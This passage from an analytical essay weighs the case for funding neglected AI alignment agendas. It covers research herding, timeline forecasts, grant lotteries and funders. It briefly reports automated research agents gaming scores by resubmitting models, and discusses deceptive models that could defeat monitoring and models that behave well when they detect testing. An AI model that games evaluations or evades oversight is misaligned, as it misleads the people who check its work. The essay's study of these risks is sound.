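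Together these seven agendas had 44 outputs, the same number as sparse coding alone. Even this count is unreliable for small agendas. An employee of AE Studio, a software company whose agenda the review calls "neglected approaches", complained that the review's entry gave the company's three outputs titles that seemed invented and cited a critique that did not seem to exist. The likely cause was a language model the reviewers had used to help process their material.

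Researchers in agent foundations and in brain-like AI safety both reject the idea that studying current language models is enough, but for different reasons. Those in agent foundations want results that would hold for any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design. Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI safety, argues that language models still have large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects on their own. He expects a more brain-like design that would keep learning from an explicit reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the system. The wrong reward function could make such a system dangerous even if today's models were perfectly aligned, so he studies the brain circuits that seem to play the same role in people.

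Funding is harder to trace than people, and the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety does not add up public funding figures. Big companies and investors fund the largest groups. The review's table of agendas lists Google as the funder of Google DeepMind, and Amazon, Google and several investment firms among the funders of Anthropic. None of the specialised agent-foundations groups belongs to an AI company.

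A minority agenda is one that few people work on and that most of the field thinks is unpromising. All seven agendas meet the first condition, but some may not meet the second. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most famous researchers in AI, and many people who work on other approaches may be glad that he is pursuing this one.

### Wentworth's charge

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* accuses most alignment researchers of choosing problems they can make progress on, even when solving them would do little to make a superintelligence safe. It compares them to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

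His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. People can see his output but can't easily measure whether he has reduced the danger.

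This effect could be strong. Suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that half of those left in the first group and a tenth of those left in the second quit each year. After three years, about six people are working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. About 85% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, even though no one has copied anyone or changed their mind about which problems matter.

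Wentworth applies the same model to companies. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will favour a safety adviser whose theory allows it over one who says that alignment is incompatible with racing. He also argues that people who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to begin, flinch, and then find a reason to work on something easier. He blames recruitment for this, because many newcomers come from student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks the hard problems need roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, and wants people with that ability to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

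Wentworth works on natural abstractions, so he is criticising his competitors. In his essay, he openly assumes that the field has chosen the wrong problems, and says that arguing the point case by case would take hundreds of pages. He also concedes that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones.

The 2025 review offers mixed evidence for Wentworth's charge. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts agendas by which of a list of core problems they might help to solve. The reviewers guess that 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values, while only six address corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist shutdown or correction. The split is uneven, but specifying human values is not an easy problem. The figures also fit poorly with Wentworth's own example, since the review lists nine outputs on Alice's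 problem, extracting latent knowledge, and six on Bob's problem, debate. He could answer that most of the nine avoid the hard part by assuming that the sensors are reliable.

### The mainstream's results

Mainstream researchers can answer that their methods are widely used because they work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications. It also says that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes, and that the field has not fully solved problems such as robustness against deliberate attack. The essay's graphs illustrate the author's intuitions and are not plots of data.

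Some mainstream work also explicitly aims to be useful on current systems. In interpretability, some researchers have moved from trying to reverse-engineer a whole network to using simpler tools on specific dangers. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the reasoning is that such tools can have an immediate, measurable effect on problems like detecting a model's hidden goals. If a tool fails, its users can find out within weeks and improve it, whereas a theorist who has misunderstood superintelligence might get no such warning.

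Wentworth's critics can also say that mainstream researchers don't assume the hard problem away. Google DeepMind's plan, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using methods such as amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge an AI's work. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, which can limit the harm even if the training has failed. Developers can start on this plan without a complete theory of agents.

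How much the second line adds depends on why the first one fails. If training and monitoring each fail in 10% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail in 1%. If whatever defeats the training also defeats the monitoring, both fail in 10%. A very capable deceptive model might defeat both, so research that starts from different assumptions could be valuable even if it is less likely to succeed on its own.

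### Applying the tests

The mainstream does moderately well on independence. A British government institute, American non-profits, AI companies and universities in several countries, including Peking University, all study current models, and these organisations have different reasons for wanting the work. But many of their researchers read the same papers and forums, and a few training programmes supply much of the field's new staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international document from July 2026, also gives prominence to evaluations and to building and checking reliable systems. It is good evidence that researchers agree but weak evidence that they agree independently, because people draft a consensus document together.

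The minority's agreement is no more independent. Its members often meet at the same conferences, and Wentworth wants them to be more separate from people who disagree with them. His impression that physicists quickly see ways into the hard problems comes from people who chose to attend a conference on such problems. In the minority's favour, its agendas rest on quite different ideas. Researchers who expect brain-like AI and those who want formal guarantees for any AI are unlikely to have copied each other.

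This test has a selection problem. If the researchers who found the hard problems important have left, those who remain may all sincerely prefer easier ones, and a private survey would show independent agreement. A funder would also have to ask the people who left. Some, like Alice, would say their problem mattered more than what they are doing now, which would support Wentworth. Others would say they came to think their problem was badly posed, which would support the majority.

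Mainstream researchers do better on stated reasons, because many of theirs concern the work itself. Some of those reasons depend on a lot of assumptions, but an outsider can at least examine those assumptions. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists about a dozen behind "steering", which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. They include that a model will learn roughly human concepts, that it will struggle to deceive people without practice, and that it will not contain a goal-seeking process of its own. The reviewers wrote this list, so steering researchers may not accept all of it, and steering could be useful even if several assumptions are false.

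Wentworth argues mostly from researchers' psychology and careers. He says that someone argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, which lets him discount any reply. His selection model is plausible, but it could equally well explain a field that chose the right problems. The case against the mainstream has to come from arguments about the problems themselves, which he leaves to other essays.

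The majority has little good evidence against the approaches it rejects. Better behaviour from language models is a real achievement, and it makes Byrnes's concern less urgent if language models turn out to be the route to human-level AI. But it does not show that his account of brain-like AI is wrong, since his claim is about systems with a different design, or that a theory of agents is impossible or unnecessary. MIRI's departure comes closer to real evidence, because the group had long experience of the approach. It could mean that the problems are too hard, which would be a judgment on the theory itself, but it could also mean only that there is too little time left to solve them or that the staff could do more good elsewhere.

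The minority also lacks results that would convince a sceptic. A good test would be to use its theories to predict something about current models that mainstream methods had missed and that anyone could check. Some agendas could produce such predictions. For example, if heuristic explanations can predict rare failures, researchers could compare them with ordinary testing on a network small enough to test exhaustively. This would be harder for agent foundations researchers, because much of their work concerns systems that do not exist yet.

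So there is good evidence that studying current models is worthwhile, but much less evidence that the neglected agendas would fail. This does not establish herding, since selection and sensible individual choices could have produced the same field. Still, a funder should not conclude that an agenda is unpromising because few researchers work on it.

How many people should work on a minority agenda depends on its chance of success. Under Kitcher's credit rule, researchers divide roughly in proportion to each approach's chance of success. That rule would put eight of the field's 620 people in agent foundations if all the other approaches together were about 76 times as likely to succeed. At a ratio of 20 to 1, it would put about 30 there. But if agent foundations needs 20 people to make much progress, the present eight may achieve little, and adding two or three more would barely help.

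## Does the neural-network case carry over to alignment?

Agreement among alignment researchers is weak evidence against the agendas they neglect, just as agreement among AI researchers was weak evidence against neural networks in 1970. But this similarity alone is not enough to support the last premise of the funding argument. Neural networks had decades to succeed, and eventually faced a test their critics accepted. They could succeed at almost any task, and in their worst years the research needed little equipment. If minority alignment agendas lack these advantages, a policy that was right for neural networks could still be wrong for those agendas.

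### Time

Forty-three years passed between *Perceptrons* and the ImageNet result. The delay did harm, but neural networks were still useful once they worked. An alignment method, however, could be useless if it arrives after companies have built the systems it was meant for.

Forecasters disagree widely about how long that leaves. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a scenario called AI 2027, forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist. It defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Its August update added a forecast by Brendan Halstead, who put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

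In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of the speed-up they now infer below 4%, so these forecasts can change a lot in response to one piece of evidence.

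The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much slower pace. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

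These forecasts are for different events. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers at one company. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the panel's question doesn't include that condition. But the definitions explain only part of the gap, since AI that can do all white-collar work is close to the panel's definition of AGI.

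The panel answered before METR's study appeared, and its members may also have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By contrast, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts imply, and the gap is growing. It uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both could be right about different companies. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), a commentary on the November update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

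Suppose that an agenda costs $2 million a year, needs 15 years, and has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a method that works. With q the chance of having those 15 years, p the chance of success, V the value of a method that arrives in time and C the cost, the agenda is worth funding if

q × p × V > C

A funder can also stop paying when time runs out. The last column of the table assumes that time runs out after five years on average if the agenda does not get its 15 years.

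| Chance of having 15 years | V needed if the funder commits all $30 million | V needed if the funder can stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1 billion | About $730 million |
| 10% | $6 billion | $2.4 billion |

The experts' medians imply roughly a 75% chance that the panel will not have agreed by late 2041 that AGI exists, so 60% is reasonable for someone who thinks the experts are a little slow to update. Halstead's August forecast gave only a 20% chance that an automated coder would arrive after January 2035, and a smaller chance that it would arrive after 2041. Someone who trusts that forecast could reasonably use about 10%, or even less since November.

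Short forecasts therefore weaken the case for slow agendas without removing it. *Quickly, There's No Time* warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come in 2027, and equally against plans that have no fallback if they come later. The case also depends on policy, because a long pause in the development of the most advanced AI would give slow agendas the years they need. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, and a funder campaigning for one has a good reason to pay now for research that would make use of it.

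### Whether AI could do the work faster

Automated researchers might shorten the 15 years. The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2026 study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

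Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked on one kind of behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it did. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying the answers of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark,

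share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one of the benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 give a mean of 0, while 0.5 on all three gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark from the agents.

For all ten kinds of behaviour, the agents' top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. At the study's rates, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs.

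The contest between the agents and human researchers favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' methods, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

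They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but the agents were tuning the model for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten kinds of behaviour.

The finding most relevant to minority agendas is that the agents' proposals were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% used one published technique, and on power seeking 95% used the same family of methods. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject unoriginal proposals, the winning methods scored as more novel than the human ones. On an open-ended audit, the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. So agents can explore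 less popular approaches when required to, but by default they will add to what the majority already does. In a single trial, the agents scored nearly nine percentage points lower without the literature survey, which suggests that they may also do worse on agendas with little published research.

The agents also need a way to score their results. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that failures that appear only over days of work would take many long runs to study. Even with good benchmarks, 2.4% of the runs involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score. Cheating would be much harder to catch on a question that only human judgment can settle.

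How much time automation saves therefore depends on the agenda. If ten of the 15 years are experiments that agents can do ten times faster, the total falls to six years. If only three are, the agenda still needs more than 12. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Cheap agents could greatly help a two-person group that can break its problem into pieces a program can score. Mostly theoretical agendas would have to wait for AI that is good at theory. By then the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect may be close, and they don't think companies are on track to align it.

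### A test that could prove the majority wrong

The ImageNet contest could change vision researchers' minds because they had accepted it as a fair test before a neural network won. Alignment also has public benchmarks, but these measure failures that mainstream researchers already know how to describe. Supporters of several minority agendas think the worst failures will appear only in more capable or differently designed systems, so good benchmark scores for either side cannot settle their disagreement with the majority.

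Forecasting could provide a fairer test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI, using only what people knew about earlier generations. Groups of human researchers could attempt the same task. Each would publish its predictions before a new model came out, and an independent body would check them. The predictions would have to be specific, because a vague one, such as that some model will deceive someone, would always come true. A group that repeatedly foresaw failures the mainstream had thought unlikely would have evidence comparable to the 2012 result.

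A cheaper version could start with the August study, which did not test whether its corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks. Rival groups could predict which of the ten corrections such training would undo, and anyone with enough GPUs could test the predictions.

Even a good contest would miss the most worrying case, a system that behaves well because it can tell that people are testing it. Theories about such systems have to rely on indirect evidence. In 2012 the majority only lost an argument about image recognition, but the clearest proof that the alignment majority is wrong might be a disaster. That is a reason to support alternatives before there is proof, but it also makes it hard for the minority to show that it deserves the money.

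Critics of theoretical work add that people reason badly over long chains of abstraction unless they keep checking their ideas against the world. Researchers on natural abstractions can partly answer this, since some evidence suggests that different models represent even unfamiliar data in similar ways. Sceptics reply that even if models share many concepts with people, nobody might be able to find a model's goal and change it. The disagreement is unresolved, but researchers can measure part of what is disputed.

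### One particular problem

To succeed, neural networks only had to be useful for something. Widrow's single neurons cancelled echoes on telephone lines, and later networks read cheques and played backgammon. A method with ten possible uses and an independent 10% chance of working for each has a 65% chance of working for at least one. An alignment agenda has to solve the problem it was made for, so if it has a 10% chance of doing that, its overall chance of success is also 10%.

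Alignment researchers have argued about this difference. One of them defended work on many unconvincing proposals, arguing that research advances through "productive mistakes", a phrase based on the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his friend Yutaka Taniyama. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and chemists worked out the formulas of simple molecules by combining several approaches, each of which captured only part of the truth. The researcher would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but thought each might reveal a different part of the problem.

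A critic objected that stories like that of neural networks begin with an unpromising idea and end with an important problem solved, but not necessarily the problem the idea was meant to solve. Alignment research needs ideas that solve the alignment problem itself. The original defence already included the concession that researchers must eventually solve the problem, but its argument was that they do so by working through insufficient ideas, which they correct, refine and mostly discard.

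The revival of neural networks supports the view that failed research can leave something useful behind, since Hinton's work on pretraining left behind the kind of neuron that the winning ImageNet network used. But this doesn't make up for the lower odds of success, because whatever survives from a failed alignment agenda still has to help with alignment. The examples are also all successes, and they took a long time. Kepler's laws, which made sun-centred astronomy accurate, were published more than 60 years after Copernicus's book.

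Two other points came up in the exchange. If funders push for variety for its own sake, they may get odd approaches from people who gave up careful reasoning too early. And alignment in the strongest sense may be impossible, as some famous problems in mathematics proved to be, so a few people should try to prove that it is. The defender of productive mistakes was open to this. An impossibility proof would be valuable even though it wouldn't solve alignment, because companies would know what not to build.

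An alignment method also has to suit the kind of AI that companies end up building. Some researchers conclude that AI research should explore many designs, while alignment research, a far smaller field, should concentrate on the leading design and switch if another overtakes it. As one of them put it, five alignment researchers should almost certainly not spread out and a million definitely should. With about 620 people in technical safety, the field is somewhere in between. Researchers can switch, as those in vision did when they learned to train deep networks within a year or two of 2012. Whether that would be fast enough for alignment again depends on the forecasts. Byrnes's work on brain-like AI helps prepare the field in case it has to switch to that design quickly.

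### Models and computing power

Hooker's argument that ideas succeed by suiting the available hardware also applies to alignment, where researchers need access to models as well. Much of the work is still cheap. The August study mostly used one GPU at a time and models with a few billion weights, and Anthropic has published the code. Theory costs even less, much as it did for the people who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s.

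Access to unreleased models is harder to get. Only Anthropic could have supplied the early version of Opus 4.8. METR was given access inside the company, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The same commentary quotes a warning that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones. An outside group could develop a method for detecting deception, test it on every model it can get, and still not know whether it works on the models that matter most.

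This favours agendas that companies can use straight away. Someone who makes a current model behave better has a measurable result, and the company has a commercial reason to provide more models and computers. But this does not explain the lack of results in agent foundations, since more GPUs would do little for people trying to define agency.

Agendas that propose a different kind of AI are probably hurt the most because, like capsule networks, they have to compete with designs that already have years of investment behind them. An early version of Bengio's Scientist AI, for instance, would probably look weak beside a leading commercial model even if the design were sound. It would be fairer to compare it with a conventional model trained with the same amount of computing power.

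### Rival readings of the same history

Supporters of minority alignment agendas can easily see themselves as the successors of Hinton's group, working on the right problem while everyone else follows the fashion. Some commenters compare them to Hinton's opponents instead. Language and vision researchers used to say that neural networks learned surface patterns without meaning or any model of the world, so their rising scores were not progress towards intelligence. The claim that work on current models makes no progress on the hard part of alignment is the same kind of argument.

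One commenter adds that simply making language models bigger was also unfashionable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone at first noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. A critic of the minority can therefore accept that popular work is often wrong and still think the minority has picked the wrong alternative.

One defence of the minority is that every field produces plenty of poor work, but in alignment the poor work also spreads best. On this view, people can often tell already that a result will be irrelevant once the rest of the problem is solved. That may be right, but the researchers who dismissed neural networks were just as confident that they could tell which work would prove irrelevant.

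The dispute over MIRI, the institute that promoted agent foundations, is about the same history. Its critics say it bet against neural networks when it hired people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy and ignored neuroscience and early deep learning. They quote blog posts from around 2007 in which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons" and made fun of people who expected a network to become intelligent because it looked like a brain.

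MIRI's defenders answer that it was trying to state clearly what could go wrong with any advanced AI, not to work out how to build one. They say it used formal logic to isolate a single difficulty, such as how an AI that modifies itself can reason about its own changes. They also say that Yudkowsky was attacking a lazy argument, and that the networks of 2007 were very different from the ones that later succeeded. In the same post he wrote admiringly about a robot controlled by a network of about 20 neurons. The critics reply that the robot's builders knew what every neuron did, which is not true of large trained networks.

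The critics are probably right about Yudkowsky's expectations. His posts suggest that he did not think neural networks would lead to general intelligence, and that counts against his judgment about how AI would develop. It counts much less against MIRI's research, which was supposed to apply to any design, although the group passed up the chance to study neural networks early. Yudkowsky also seems to have been right about one problem with neural networks. In a 2008 essay he complained that they were opaque and that their developers had not been thinking about long-term safety. Interpretability, which tries to reduce that opacity, is now the largest specialised area of technical safety research.

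One of the critics still thought it had been reasonable for at least one team to pursue MIRI's approach, in case the connectionists turned out to be wrong. By that reasoning, a funder in 2007 should have supported both MIRI and Hinton.

Each side in alignment resembles Hinton's group in some ways and his opponents in others:

| Group | Size and money | Results | Gains from more data and computing |
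|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's group before 2012 | Small | Good on digits and speech, which some sceptics dismissed as too easy | Large |
| Vision researchers using hand-designed features | Large | Best on the field's own tests until 2012 | Small |
| Theory-minded alignment researchers | Small | Few that others can check | Small so far |
| Mainstream alignment researchers | Large | Good on measured failures, which the minority thinks beside the point | Probably large |

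A group's small size is the least informative of these signs, since the people who kept working on Cyc and cold fusion were also few. A better sign is how the group reacts to failure. Hinton kept trying to get networks to learn, but he gave up Boltzmann machines for backpropagation when the Boltzmann machines did not work in practice, and his laboratory won ImageNet without pretraining. Lenat's team went on adding facts to Cyc by hand for decades. A funder can ask the leaders of an agenda which result would make them change their method, and whether they have ever changed it because of a result. MIRI does better on this question than its critics might expect, because it ended its technical programme.

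By this standard, the fifth premise is true of some minority agendas and false of others. Supporters of heuristic explanations could test them on small networks today and find out fairly soon whether they need another method. A theory of agents that nobody can check for 15 years lacks that advantage, so the history of neural networks is not a reason to fund it. A funder would need another reason, such as a good chance of a long pause in AI development.

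## Ways of protecting minority research, and what each costs

A funder that wants to support some minority agendas can give a few people long grants, award grants by lottery, set aside part of its budget, or pay for computers instead of salaries. Each arrangement attracts different researchers and wastes money in a different way. Economists and evaluators have tested some of them, mostly in biology and medicine.

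### Long grants to people instead of projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of leading American biologists. The first was 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich private charity, appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The second was 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research.

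A standard NIH grant paid for a specified project, typically for three years, and the agency was unforgiving of failure when the grant came up for renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute usually appointed a person for five years and let them change direction at any time. Its first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

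Hughes had not chosen its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled the investigators'. They then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. Investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had published before. The gap between the groups opened only four or five years after the appointments, so a two-year grant would have ended before the gap appeared.

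The Hughes investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The Hughes committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The study included only scientists who were already successful, so it supports giving good researchers time and freedom, but not funding a group because its field has rejected it.

Hughes ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the next, when recent results counted for much more. Long support without a strict review can keep a failing method going, as it did with Cyc.

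Freedom to change direction may matter as much as the grant's length. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three projects, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, though he believed that failure would end his NIH funding. He had strong evidence within four years and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

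### Lotteries among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. Supporters argue that experts can recognise a bad proposal but rank good ones unreliably, and tend to favour well-known people and familiar ideas.

A lottery also makes a fair experiment possible, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers. The first randomised study of this kind, in which Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre took part, used a lottery run by New Zealand's Health Research Council. It followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers and got 6% more citations. With so few people, the true effect on papers could be anywhere from a third fewer to 39% more. The study was too small to settle whether winning money helps, and it did not test whether choosing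 by lottery works better than choosing by review.

The scheme evaluated in most detail is 1000 Ideas, an Austrian Science Fund (FWF) programme for ideas that are too risky for its ordinary grants. Reviewers do not know who the applicants are. Two members of the fund's board score each proposal, and an international jury discusses the most promising ones. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and puts others it considers worth funding into a pool. The board then draws sealed letters from the pool to choose about as many winners as the jury recommended directly.

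*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme made 107 grants from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025, at a total cost of €16.3 million. About a fifth of the grant holders who answered a survey said their original approach had failed. Citations to the projects' papers varied more than citations to papers from FWF's ordinary grants, as one would expect from riskier research. Grant holders also reported €47.5 million in later funding, nearly three times the programme's cost, but some would have won other grants without the programme.

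Vingre and colleagues also found that under the lottery, an applicant's past citations mattered less and signs of novelty mattered more. A random draw should weaken the effect of past citations. The novelty result is more surprising, because a fair draw gives novel proposals no advantage. It probably reflects which proposals reached the pool, or chance, since the evaluators warn that the pool was small.

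The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used both a jury and a lottery in one programme. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation drew the same number at random from all the eligible ones. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. Women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four. Publication is a low standard, so the jury's choices may still have been better, but these figures do not support critics who expected quality to collapse.

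Drawing lots before the review instead of after it saves more work, because reviewers read fewer proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that drawing lots first reduced the cost of a German funding scheme. But it throws away more information. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, found that past performance predicts later impact, though imperfectly. They propose a biased lottery as a compromise. If the bias favours people with strong records, it will work against most groups doing minority research.

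Even a lottery that gives every acceptable proposal an equal chance does little to protect unpopular ideas in particular. If one in twenty of the acceptable proposals is unfashionable, about one in twenty of the winners will be too, and reviewers can still keep an idea out of the draw by judging the proposal unacceptable.

Lotteries are also a poor way to keep a group going. In its latest round of small grants, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that about 60% of applicants passed the quality check in earlier rounds. At that rate, each applicant in the draw would have roughly a one in three chance of winning, and a group that had to win three such draws in a row would survive about 4% of the time. Applicant numbers also rose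 by about 70% after the Academy introduced the lottery, so more people spent time on applications that failed.

### A reserved share of the budget

1000 Ideas also has its own budget of about €3 million a year, so unusual proposals compete only with each other. It supports around 20 projects a year, while the Austrian fund's main programme supports about 300. Vingre argues in *Funding high-risk research* that conventional programmes could not easily offer the same protection.

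But a separate budget is easy to cut. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) skipped the programme's 2023 round for lack of money, and it says its planned improvements depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

Critics also object that reserved money attracts weak work. Researchers whose proposals keep failing can start calling them neglected, and a funder who has to spend the money must take the best of what arrives. A funder can learn little from such labels. In the Austrian survey, 86% of funded applicants and 84% of rejected applicants strongly agreed that their project was novel or unconventional. A funder can limit the damage by treating the reserved share as a maximum and carrying unspent money over to the next year.

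### Alignment funders in 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough estimates of what the main funders of AI safety spend, including on policy and other non-technical work. These are the largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors whom it advises |
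| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 70% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and would provide over half of its total for 2026. The bulletin may count some money twice because funders also give to each other.

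Having several funders helps because an idea needs only one of them to fund it. If four funders each have a 20% chance of backing an unusual idea and decide independently, it has a 59% chance of finding support. If all four follow the same advisers, its chance is still only 20%. But bad ideas also become more likely to get funding, and applicants have to write four proposals. Funders of alignment research are also less independent than their number suggests, since Tallinn and Moskovitz each support more than one of them.

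Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Its technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to the training programme MATS's page for future grantmakers, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The team's trainees assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress more work would bring. They also try to interest researchers in neglected work. This can produce groups that a call for proposals would not have. But a neglected agenda may still get nothing if the staff think it is intractable.

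Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are also short. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. According to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million. The institute limits grants to £1 million per project, and the average grant was about £450,000.

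*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official call for proposals, welcomes people from fields that have never considered AI alignment. Applicants send a short expression of interest, and those shortlisted write a full proposal. The call seeks research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Several minority agendas could fit, but the call selects proposals by topic, not by how neglected their approach is. The grants are too recent to have produced much.

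AE Studio, the software company with a "neglected approaches" agenda, comes closest to funding research because it is neglected. It uses consulting profits to pay its own researchers, who look for neglected ideas that seem creative and plausible, and ask outside alignment researchers for suggestions. No outside panel has to approve their choices. This lets them pursue odd ideas, but the people who choose an idea also carry it out and have an interest in its success. AE Studio has too few listed results so far to tell whether it chooses well.

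### Computing power and access to models

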